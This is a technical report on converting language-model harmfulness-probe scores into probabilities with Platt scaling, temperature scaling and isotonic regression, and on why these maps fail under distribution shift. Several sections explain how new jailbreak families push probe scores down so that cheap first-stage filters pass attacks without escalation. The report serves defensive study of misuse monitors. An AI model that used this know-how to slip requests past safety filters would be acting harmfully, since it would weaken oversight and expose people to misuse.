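# Why Platt scaling and isotonic calibration of probe scores break under distribution shift

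## Probe scores, probabilities and shifted inputs

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that scores a prompt using a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while turning the prompt into a reply. The score is meant to rise with the prompt's harmful intent. AI companies use such probes to filter out misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two standard ways to convert a classifier's raw score into a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The resulting probability, for example that 70% of prompts with a given score are harmful, holds for prompts like those used in the fit.

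A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that the model answers it. The text it adds around the request is its wrapper. Jailbreaks come in families that share a general disguise, such as a fictional story or a cipher, and attackers keep inventing new families. If an operator calibrated a probe before a family existed, the probe's probabilities can be badly wrong for prompts from that family.

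### From activations to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. To build a linear probe, a developer picks a layer, runs labelled prompts through the model and boils each prompt down to one vector x, often by averaging over tokens. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b, and the score is

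s = w·x + b

The fitting procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ(s) for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a benign one. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps any score to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes can be trained on a few hundred prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in the preprint *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). He averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, which gives 4,096 numbers per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in the Anthropic blog post *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. Their probes that averaged over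 the whole prompt did poorly on long inputs because averaging diluted short dangerous passages. Scoring each token, smoothing the scores with a moving average and keeping the highest value worked better.

The score depends on x only along the direction w. As Tsatsos points out, an activation can move any distance perpendicular to w without changing the score, so very different prompts can get the same score. The sigmoid output σ(s) lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but whether it is calibrated has to be measured, and the result depends on which prompts the probe receives.

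### Block, escalate or pass

The simplest rule blocks every prompt whose probe score is above a threshold. Real systems tend to add a middle option. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind preprint, describes a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one are treated as attacks, and the rest go to a full language model, which judges them more slowly and at much greater expense. Pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the inference cost, though the error bars are wide.

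The team writes that these findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, they favour a nonlinear probe, which passes the activations through a small neural network and then averages the outputs with learned weights inside sliding windows.

Anthropic's system relies on a linear probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate fine-tuned classifier. The accompanying preprint, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It describes the run as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it.

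### Why a ranking is not enough

Neither cascade strictly needs a probability. Kramár and colleagues searched for the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with weight 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms among benign security questions that resemble attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds in their comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They call this "calibrating" the classifier, but this report uses the word in a different sense.

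With trustworthy probabilities, an operator can calculate when to pass, block or further check a prompt. Suppose that blocking a benign prompt incurs a loss of 1 and passing a harmful one incurs a loss of 19. If a prompt has probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 19p for passing it and 1 − p for blocking it, so blocking is better when p exceeds 1/20. Now add a second check that never errs and incurs a loss of 0.1. Using the check is the best option when 0.1 is less than both 19p and 1 − p, which means p is between roughly 0.005 and 0.9. If the losses change, the operator can recompute these two cutoffs without changing the classifier. A ranking cannot supply the cutoffs, because it shows which prompts are more likely to be harmful but not how likely any of them is to be harmful.

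Combining detectors raises the same need. For escalated exchanges, Anthropic's system computes 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's, a logit being the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). Such an average makes sense if a logit of 2 from one detector carries about as much evidence as a logit of 2 from the other. Take an invented case in which a new wrapper drags the probe's logit down to −6 while the classifier's stands, correctly, at +2. The weighted sum is −2.4, or a probability of about 0.08, and the detector that is confidently wrong has won. (In the actual cascade so low a probe score would presumably never reach the classifier.)

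Distribution shift also affects operators who threshold raw scores without converting them to probabilities. A threshold that yields a 0.1% refusal rate on last year's conversations may yield a different rate next month if the new prompts score differently.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A calibration map is a function that converts probe scores into probabilities. These probabilities are calibrated if, among prompts assigned probability p, a fraction p are harmful. Several metrics measure different aspects of how well the probabilities work.

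AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½·P(s₊ = s₋)

It measures ranking only. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N prompts into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap in each bin between the mean prediction p̄ and the observed share of harmful prompts ȳ, weighting each bin k by its size n:

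ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N)·|ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign:

Brier = (1/N)·Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Calibration slope and intercept come from a logistic regression of the labels on the predicted log-odds:

log-odds(harmful) = intercept + slope·logit(p)

Ideally, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, or overconfident. A positive intercept with slope 1 means they are all too low.

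An example with ten prompts shows how calibration can change while ranking stays the same. Five prompts have a predicted probability of harm of 0.2, and one of them is harmful. The other five have a predicted probability of 0.8, and four of them are harmful. The predictions match the frequencies exactly, so ECE is 0. Of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in 16 and ties in 8, so AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. In the lower rows of the table, the probabilities are distorted but the prompts keep the same order.

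| Probabilities | Lower five | Upper five | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Odds divided by four | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.221 | 0.215 | 1 | 1.39 |

Applying a strictly increasing function to a probe's scores does not change its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores order the prompts, and the function preserves that order. So a published AUROC, however high, is no evidence about the quality of a probe's probabilities.

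ECE can also be low for a useless probe. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a Google benchmark of how classifiers' probabilities hold up when inputs change, notes that predicting the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated but useless. In the example, giving all ten prompts 0.5 yields an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score rises to 0.25 because it rewards telling prompts apart as well as calibration. But the paper also warns that the Brier score is insensitive to predictions about rare events, which is a problem for a filter meant to find rare prompts. An ECE pooled over all traffic has a similar weakness.

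Ordinary AUROC can also mislead when a filter screens millions of benign prompts. Such a filter must run at a tiny false-alarm rate, but most of the area under the curve lies at false-alarm rates no operator would accept. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore spaced false-alarm rates logarithmically and counted only the range from 0.1% to 10%.

### Three ways for inputs to shift

The source is the distribution of prompts used to fit the calibration map, and the target is the distribution the map is used on. A frozen map is fitted once on the source and applied unchanged to the target. How it fails depends on what differs between the two distributions.

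Under label shift, the share of harmful prompts changes, but the distribution of scores within the harmful and benign classes stays the same. Anthropic's bioweapons training set was half harmful, whereas Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful prompts make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. If 90% of prompts with a given score are harmful when the classes are evenly mixed, fewer than 1% of prompts with that score are harmful when only one prompt in a thousand is. Real traffic also differs from synthetic training prompts in style and topic, so label shift is only part of the gap between training and production.

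Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of harm given the full input stays the same. For example, if an operator moves a filter fitted on general chat to a coding assistant, the filter sees far more code snippets, but any particular prompt is as harmful as it was before. Kramár and colleagues built something like this into their benchmark by taking ordinary validation traffic from outside coding and ordinary test traffic from coding. Because a probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score, the probability of harm given the *score* can change even when covariate shift holds exactly.

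In conditional score shift, the distribution of scores within a class changes, as when harmful prompts are wrapped in jailbreaks. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averages over the prompt missed 13.7% of a set of harmful cyber prompts at one fixed threshold. With known jailbreaks applied to the same prompts, it missed 70.5% at that threshold because their scores had fallen. The probe missed 99.1% of harmful requests placed in very long prompts full of code.

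These categories overlap. A wave of wrapped attacks can count as covariate shift, since a person reading the whole prompt would judge it as before, and still cause a severe conditional score shift for the probe. It may also cause label shift if attackers send more prompts than they used to.

### Errors in both directions

A frozen calibration map can wrongly give a benign prompt a high probability. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest, flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but are not. The map can also give an attack a probability near zero, as would happen to most of the wrapped prompts in the Gemini study if someone fitted a map to the plain ones. Reducing one error can increase the other. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the plain average with the peak of a moving average, the linear probe's miss rate on jailbreaks fell to about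 3%, but it then flagged 75% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

A false alarm annoys a user or triggers an unnecessary second check, which can correct the mistake, but an attack given a probability near zero passes without a check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this as a danger of multi-stage filters: if an attacker can make the lightweight first stage certain that a prompt is safe, the stronger classifier never receives it. The operator also gets no label for that prompt, so it can't help them notice that the calibration map has become wrong.

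## How Platt scaling and isotonic regression map scores to probabilities

The sigmoid output of a logistic regression is sometimes a decent probability without recalibration. *Probability calibration*, a page in the scikit-learn user guide, describes logistic regression as more likely than other classifiers to be well calibrated. But its example uses data that fit the logistic model and a well-tuned penalty on the weights. Conditions are much less favorable for probes trained on a few hundred prompts.

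### Why a raw probe score is overconfident

When there are far more dimensions than prompts, as in Tsatsos's probe (4,096 against 450), a flat boundary can nearly always separate the harmful training prompts from the benign ones without error, even if the labels were random.

When a probe perfectly separates the training data, the cross-entropy loss has no minimum. Suppose a harmful training prompt has a score of 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Doubling w and b doubles the score and cuts the loss to 0.13. Multiplying the original w and b by ten gives a probability of 0.99995 and a loss of almost zero. The boundary stays in the same place but the loss falls, so the fitting procedure keeps enlarging the weights. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes how the classifier then becomes nearly a step function,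 with outputs close to 0 or 1. Such a classifier is overconfident unless the activations determine the label almost completely.

In practice, regularisation stops the growth by penalising the squared length of w. The strength of the penalty determines how large the scores get. A weak penalty produces extreme probabilities, while a very strong one pushes them all towards the middle. Developers often choose the strength that gives the best accuracy, but Bai and colleagues note that a different strength may be best for calibration. A score of 6 from one probe may therefore be no stronger evidence than a score of 2 from another.

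Having more prompts than dimensions reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Bai and colleagues analysed unregularised logistic regression with n training examples and d dimensions, in an idealised case where the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model. They proved that when n and d are both large and n is much larger than d, the classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

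The reason is visible in their formula. Let w* be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one and θ the angle between them. Among inputs that the classifier gives probability p, the true share of positives is

average over Z of σ( (‖w*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖)·logit(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ·Z )

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the fitted weights are too long or point in the wrong direction, the first term shrinks. The second term is the part of the true log-odds that lies perpendicular to ŵ, which the score cannot register. Averaging over it pulls the share towards one half.

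Suppose, with invented values, that the true length is 2, the fitted length is 4 and the cosine is 0.6. The true log-odds then average only 0.3 times the classifier's log-odds, and the hidden part has a standard deviation of 1.6. Inputs to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 are positive about 65% of the time.

Bai and colleagues' simulations with 100 dimensions agreed with the theory, and the overconfidence grew as d/n rose from 0.01 to 0.25. They also found overconfidence in a logistic regression on 25,000 real images with 3,072 features each. They did not test probes on language-model activations, which need not be Gaussian. If Cunningham and colleagues' 70,000 training prompts had 4,096 features each, d/n would be about 0.06, within the simulated range. For Tsatsos's probe, d/n is about 9, so the training data are separable and only the penalty keeps the weights finite.

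Replacing 0.95 with 0.65 makes the probability right on average, but inputs that share the score still get the same probability. In the invented example, the true probability is about 0.33 for an input one standard deviation below the average and 0.92 for one that far above it. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls calibration "only a very partial fix" for this reason.

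### Fitting Platt's curve

Platt (1999) designed his method for support vector machines, classifiers that output a score but no probability. It works just as well as a second step after a probe. The developer trains the probe, freezes w and b, and then fits a logistic regression with a single input, the score:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·s + c)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of harm are a·s + c. The slope a stretches or shrinks the scores, and the intercept c moves them all up or down. If a is 1 and c is 0, the result is the raw sigmoid output. An overconfident probe needs a slope below 1. In the invented example above, a slope of about 0.21 maps 0.95 to 0.65 and 0.80 to 0.57.

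Calibration should use scores from prompts held out from the probe's training. If the training set is separable, for example, every harmful training prompt scores above every benign one, and a curve fitted to those scores would be far too steep. The scikit-learn documentation warns of the same bias for classifiers in general.

With only 450 prompts, holding some out leaves noticeably fewer for training, so developers often use cross-validation. They might split the prompts into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every prompt has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. One option in scikit-learn keeps all five probes, each with its own calibration map, and averages their probabilities. The other fits one map to the pooled scores and applies it to a new probe trained on all the prompts. This takes less compute to run, but the new probe's scores may be on a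 slightly different scale from the scores used to fit the map.

To find a and c, the developer minimises the log loss, which is the cross-entropy from the previous section with a target t for each prompt:

loss = −Σᵢ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that this loss is convex in the two parameters, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode mistakenly reused the last example's target when computing the loss, and that numerical overflows sometimes kept it from reaching the best fit. Their corrected version went into LIBSVM, a popular support vector machine library.

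At the minimum, Σ(tᵢ − pᵢ) and Σsᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) are both zero, so the average probability matches the average target and the errors have no linear trend in the score. The fit guarantees only these two properties. The curve can still be wrong at any particular score, depending on the shape of the data.

Platt did not use 0 and 1 as targets. With N₊ harmful and N₋ benign prompts in the calibration set, his targets are

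t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for harmful prompts, t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for benign prompts

With 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts, the targets are 0.995 and 0.004. With 20 harmful prompts, the upper target drops to 0.955. The formula follows from applying Bayes' rule to a class whose N members all have the same label, with a uniform prior on how often that label occurs. The smoothing matters most when the held-out scores are also separable. Targets of 0 and 1 would then drive the slope to infinity, but the smoothed targets keep it finite because an infinitely steep curve has infinite loss under them. The smoothed targets do not cap the output, so a new prompt that scores far below everything in the calibration set can still get a probability very near zero.

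### When the curve has the right shape

Platt's curve is exact if the true log-odds of harm are a linear function of the score. The standard case in which this happens is two bell curves of equal width. Suppose benign scores are Gaussian with mean m₀, harmful scores are Gaussian with mean m₁, both have variance v, and a share π of the prompts is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds at score s are the log of the ratio of the two densities plus the log of the prior odds:

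log-odds(s) = −(s − m₁)²/(2v) + (s − m₀)²/(2v) + log(π/(1 − π))

Expanding the squares, the two s² terms cancel, which leaves

log-odds(s) = s·(m₁ − m₀)/v − (m₁² − m₀²)/(2v) + log(π/(1 − π))

So a is (m₁ − m₀)/v, and the other two terms make up c. With means of −2 and 2, a variance of 4 and equal numbers in each class, a = 1 and c = 0, so the raw probe is already calibrated. If weaker regularisation triples all the scores, the means become −6 and 6 and the variance becomes 36, so the right slope is 12/36, or one third. The share of harmful prompts affects only c, which falls by 6.9 if that share drops from one half to one in a thousand.

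If the variances differ, the s² terms no longer cancel:

log-odds(s) = ½(1/v₀ − 1/v₁)·s² + (m₁/v₁ − m₀/v₀)·s + constant

Suppose scores are normally distributed in each class, with mean −2 and variance 1 for benign prompts, and mean 2 and variance 4 for harmful prompts, perhaps because harmful requests are more varied. A score of −6 is then four standard deviations below both means. The harmful density is half as high there because it is twice as wide, so with equal numbers in each class the probability of harm is one in three. Prompts with lower scores are even more likely to be harmful. A Platt curve fitted to these classes would give a score of −6 a probability well under 1%, because its log-odds are linear in the score and cannot rise again as the score falls. This hardly matters on the source distribution, where almost no prompt scores that low, but it would matter if a new wrapper gave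 many attacks such low scores.

Real probe scores need not meet the equal-variance condition. If a calibration set mixes plain harmful requests with several jailbreak families, the distribution of its harmful scores will probably have several humps. Anthropic's probe uses the peak token score, which also tends to have a skewed distribution because it is the maximum of many numbers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because other pairs of distributions also give linear log-odds. A moderate departure from it may do little damage where most of the scores lie. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the sigmoid can perform poorly on highly imbalanced data, where the two variances often differ.

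Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, study linear classifiers with Gaussian features when the numbers of samples and features grow at comparable rates. They estimate the angle between the fitted and true weights and use it to build a provably calibrated predictor. Under certain conditions, Platt scaling converges to the same predictor. This supports using Platt scaling on probes to the extent that activations behave like Gaussian features and prompts keep coming from the same distribution.

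### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept:

p = σ(s/T)

Temperature scaling replaces the slope a with 1/T, where the temperature T is a positive number. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, describe it as a popular choice for neural networks with many output classes, where one scalar rescales the scores of every class. As with Platt scaling, developers fit T by minimizing log loss on held-out data. Some researchers, including Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, treat "temperature scaling" and "Platt scaling" as synonyms, but temperature scaling has no intercept, which makes a real difference for a two-class probe.

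A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards one half, which is the correction a separable probe needs. But a prompt with a score of 0 gets a probability of 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't correct a probe whose scores are all too high or account for a change in the share of harmful prompts. In the Gaussian example, reducing that share from one half to one in a thousand required an intercept of −6.9, which no value of T can supply. Temperature scaling does need few labels, because it has only one parameter to estimate.

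### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the S-shape. It only requires that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Vovk (2012), in *Venn predictors and isotonic regression*, credits Zadrozny and Elkan with introducing its use for probability forecasting. The method chooses the outputs p₁, p₂, … that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²  subject to pᵢ ≥ pⱼ whenever sᵢ ≥ sⱼ

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact isotonic regression fit. It sorts the prompts by score and puts each one in its own block, with the prompt's label as the block's value. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives the new block the average of its labels. It then checks the merged block against the one below, since the merge may have put those two out of order.

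If six held-out prompts, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the only violation is the 1 followed by a 0. Merging those two prompts gives a block with the value 0.5, which is between the 0s below and the 1s above, so the algorithm stops at 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 require more merges. The third and fourth prompts merge to 0.5, which is less than the second prompt's 1, so all three merge to 2/3. The fifth prompt's 0 is less than 2/3, so it joins the block too, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

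The following table applies all the methods to the first example, with invented scores.

| Score | Label | Raw σ(s) | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1 |

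The scores are symmetric around zero, so the intercept in Platt scaling is 0 and the curve differs from temperature scaling only because of the smoothed targets, which are 0.8 and 0.2 for three prompts per class. Six prompts are far too few for any real use, but they show that isotonic regression can output probabilities of 0 and 1 from very little data, while Platt scaling gives less extreme ones.

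Isotonic regression also changes the ranking because it introduces ties, according to the scikit-learn documentation. In the table, the harmful prompt with score −1 ranks below the benign one with score 1, and isotonic regression makes them equal, which raises AUROC from 8/9 to 8.5/9. *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) showed that this happens in general, because the algorithm is equivalent to drawing a straight line over every dent in the curve of true alarms against false alarms. This gain is on the prompts used for the fit and may not carry over to new ones. Expected calibration error also has to be measured on fresh prompts to be meaningful. If the developer groups the fitted prompts by their isotonic output, the error is zero by construction, since each block's output is its observed share of harmful prompts.

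### The flat ends and the need for data

Isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly 0 to every calibration prompt that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one, and exactly 1 to every prompt that scores above the highest-scoring benign one. Implementations commonly extend the lowest and highest fitted values to scores outside the calibration range.

Isotonic regression can assign a probability of zero based on few examples. Suppose the bottom block contains 30 prompts, all benign. If one in ten prompts in that score range were harmful, all 30 would still be benign by chance about 4% of the time. Platt's smoothing formula would give the block a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03. Under the invented losses from the previous section, the operator would run a second check on a prompt with probability 0.03 but pass one with probability 0.

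The same zero causes problems when detectors are combined. Its log-odds are minus infinity, so in a weighted sum of logits like Anthropic's it would override any finite evidence from the other classifier. The log loss is also infinite when a harmful prompt gets probability 0. Researchers usually clip the probabilities to avoid these infinities. Afrin and Shihab (2026) clip them at one in a million when they compute the loss in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a preprint on language models that grade answers. Clipping keeps the arithmetic finite, but the clipped value depends on the limit the researchers chose, not on the number of prompts in the block.

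Isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling because it estimates the value of each block from only the prompts inside it, while Platt scaling estimates two numbers from all the prompts. According to the scikit-learn guide, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better above roughly 1,000 samples, but overfits more easily on small datasets. The guide takes this threshold from a 2005 comparison of classifiers by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, which predates language-model probes by many years.

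By that rule, Tsatsos's 450 prompts would be too few and Cunningham and colleagues' 70,000 would be plenty, if they set aside a reasonable share for calibration. For a filter, though, the total count can mislead. If the operator wants to refuse 0.1% of benign traffic, only about one of 1,000 benign prompts will score above the threshold, so the map is least certain in the range of scores that matters most to the filter.

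Isotonic regression can be inaccurate even with a fair amount of data. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) notes that it often produces miscalibrated probabilities, and Vovk's note cites experiments with the same finding. Vovk's alternative, the Venn–Abers predictor, gets two probabilities for each new prompt by running isotonic regression twice, once with the prompt added as benign and once as harmful. If a new prompt scores below the 30 benign ones, the first run gives it 0, and the second pools it with all 30 and gives it 1/31, or about 0.03. The gap between the two values shows how limited the evidence is, which a single isotonic fit does not show.

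Vovk proves that these predictors are well calibrated if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the prompts arrive carries no information. This condition holds for prompts from one unchanging source, but it fails if the calibration set predates a jailbreak family that appears in later traffic.

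## How a change of inputs makes a fitted map wrong

Bayes' rule separates the log-odds of harm at a given score into two terms, and a change in either one can make a calibration map wrong. Let π be the share of harmful prompts, f₁(s) the density of scores among harmful prompts and f₀(s) the density among benign ones. Then

log-odds(harm given s) = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(f₁(s)/f₀(s))

The first term is the prior log-odds, which is the same at every score. The second is the log-likelihood ratio, the evidence that the score adds. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit only the sum of these terms on source prompts, so a frozen map stays right on the target only if the sum at each score is the same there as on the source.

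The failures below all use the same example. Benign scores follow N(−2, 1) and harmful scores follow N(2, 1), where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The classes are equally common. By the formula in the previous section, the correct map is logit p = 4s, and AUROC is 0.998. We assume the developer had unlimited calibration data, so the map is exactly right on the source and every later error comes from the shift.

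The map stays correct if the changes in the evidence and prior terms cancel. Suppose traffic drifts towards higher scores, so that each class's mean rises by half a point and the harmful share rises from 50% to 88%. The evidence term falls to 4s − 2 and the prior term rises from 0 to 2, so their sum is unchanged and the map is still right. Covariate shift has this effect when a classifier's score keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. In a simulation from the preprint *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), the input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the chance of a positive label is σ(x). Shifting the distribution of x within that interval doesn't change the relation between score and label. A probe's score keeps much less of the information in its input, so covariate shift can break its map, as a later example will show.

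### The share of harmful prompts changes

Suppose only 1% of the target's prompts are harmful, and the score distribution within each class stays the same. The prior log-odds fall from 0 to −4.6, and the correct map becomes logit p = 4s − 4.6. At a score of 1, the frozen map gives a probability of 0.98, but the correct probability is 0.36.

The map's error in log-odds is 4.6 at every score, but its practical effect is concentrated among the flagged prompts, those given a probability above 0.5. Of 10,000 target prompts, 100 are harmful, and the map flags about 98 of them along with about 225 of the 9,900 benign ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged prompts are therefore harmful, compared with 98% on the source. The average predicted probability over all target prompts is 4.4%, more than four times the true share of harmful prompts.

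AUROC is still 0.998, because it compares harmful prompts with benign ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Tasche (2025), who works on credit risk, points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that if AUROC differs between source and target, the shift between them cannot be label shift alone. Checking this requires labelled target prompts, and an unchanged AUROC proves little, since other shifts can also leave it unchanged.

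The same asymmetry appears in medicine. Van Amsterdam's preprint *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) simulates a diagnostic test whose reading follows N(1, 1) in sick patients and N(0, 1) in healthy ones. Prevalence is 20% in a screening programme and 50% in a hospital. A model fitted on the screening patients would give 0.2 to a hospital patient whose correct probability is 0.5, though it ranks patients equally well in both places. He also compared published AUROCs for cardiovascular models with those from later validation studies. The AUROCs varied less for diagnostic models than for models that forecast future illness, as his theory predicts. But only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures.

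### An attack lowers the harmful scores

With equal classes again, suppose that a new jailbreak family replaces the old harmful prompts and its scores follow N(0, 1) instead of N(2, 1). The slope of the correct map is the gap between the class means divided by the variance. That slope is now 2, and the correct map is logit p = 2s + 2.

At a score of −1, the frozen map gives a 0.02 probability of an attack, but the correct probability is 0.50. Almost all source prompts with that score were benign, whereas half of the target prompts with it are attacks. Even at −2, the centre of the benign cluster, the map gives 0.0003 when the correct probability is 0.12.

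Recall at p = 0.5, the fraction of harmful prompts that get at least that probability, falls from 98% to 50%. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.92, which many developers would still consider good. These AUROC values come from a formula for equal-variance normal distributions that Tasche also uses, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving d from 4 to 2 lowers AUROC only slightly because benign prompts still score lower than most attacks. Recall falls much further because the threshold stayed midway between the old means, exactly where the new attacks are centred, so half of them score below it.

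The invented cascade from the first section lets prompts below about 0.005 pass unchecked. If it used the frozen map, about one in 2,000 harmful prompts would pass unchecked on the source, and almost one in ten would with the new family.

A real attack wave would seldom replace every older attack. If half of the harmful prompts still follow N(2, 1), the correct probability at a score of −1 is 0.34, still about 19 times the map's output. A low base rate can hide the error. If the new family replaces all the older attacks but only 1% of prompts are harmful, the correct probability at −1 is 0.01. The map's 0.02 looks fairly accurate there only because it overstates the prior log-odds by 4.6 and understates the evidence by 4, and these errors nearly cancel.

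### Scores shrink or stretch

The scale of the scores can change too. If a different prompt format halved every score, benign scores would follow N(−1, 0.25) and harmful ones N(1, 0.25). The means would be half as far apart and the variance a quarter as large, so the correct slope would double to 8. The frozen map would then be underconfident, giving 0.88 at a score of 0.5 when the correct probability is 0.98. If every score doubled instead, the correct slope would be 2 and the frozen map would be overconfident, since the correct probability at 0.5 would be 0.73.

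"Compression" can therefore mean two different changes. Halving every score makes the frozen map too shallow. Moving the class means to −1 and 1 while leaving the variance at 1 makes it too steep, because the classes overlap more and each unit of score is weaker evidence of the class. The first change leaves AUROC at 0.998, and the second lowers it to 0.92. An operator who knew only that average scores had moved closer to zero could not tell whether to raise or lower the slope.

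Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) proved in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* that if calibrated log-likelihood ratios are Gaussian, the two classes must have equal variances and opposite means, and the variance must equal the gap between the means. The example satisfies this on the source, where the map's outputs, 4s, have means of −8 and 8 and a variance of 16. After every score doubles, the gap is 32 and the variance is 64. The calibration slope is the gap divided by the variance, which is now 0.5. Halved scores give 8/4, or 2, and the new jailbreak family gives 8/16, or 0.5.

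A fitted map can stay accurate on new data. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted linear maps on trials from the 2008 round of a US government speaker-recognition evaluation and applied them to the 2010 round. Averaged over 25 combinations of recording lengths, the loss from the resulting errors was 0.375, close to the minimum possible for the same scores, 0.370. This result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because their authors try to disguise their requests and, as far as the paper indicates, the 2010 speakers were not trying to disguise their voices.

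### Scores leave the fitted range

A map fitted to a real calibration set also has to cover scores for which it has no data. Suppose an attack scores −6. In the source distribution, fewer than one benign prompt in 30,000 scores that low, and practically no harmful prompt does. Platt scaling extrapolates its line to log-odds of −24, a probability of about four in a hundred billion. Isotonic regression assigns the value of its lowest block, which is exactly 0.

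The log loss is 24 for the Platt output and infinite for the isotonic output. Clipping only the isotonic output at one in a million reduces its loss to 13.8, so the isotonic map appears better than the Platt map. The preprint *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) clips at the same limit but also reports how many predictions lie within one in a million of 0 or 1, so readers can at least see how often the limit matters.

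An isotonic map can output 0 well inside the fitted range. With 500 harmful prompts in the calibration set, the lowest harmful score would typically be around −1, and every score below it gets 0. When the harmful scores move to N(0, 1), about 16% of the attacks score below −1 and get 0. Their scores are not unusual, because ordinary benign prompts score in the same range.

### The ranking disappears or reverses

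A stronger version of the same attack could push harmful scores down to N(−2, 1), the benign distribution. The score is then uninformative, so AUROC is 0.5 and the correct probability is 0.5 at every score, but the frozen map still gives probabilities from near 0 to near 1. If the attack lowers harmful scores further, to N(−4, 1), the correct map is logit p = −2s − 6, which falls as the score rises. At a score of −4, the correct probability is 0.88, but the frozen map gives about one in ten million.

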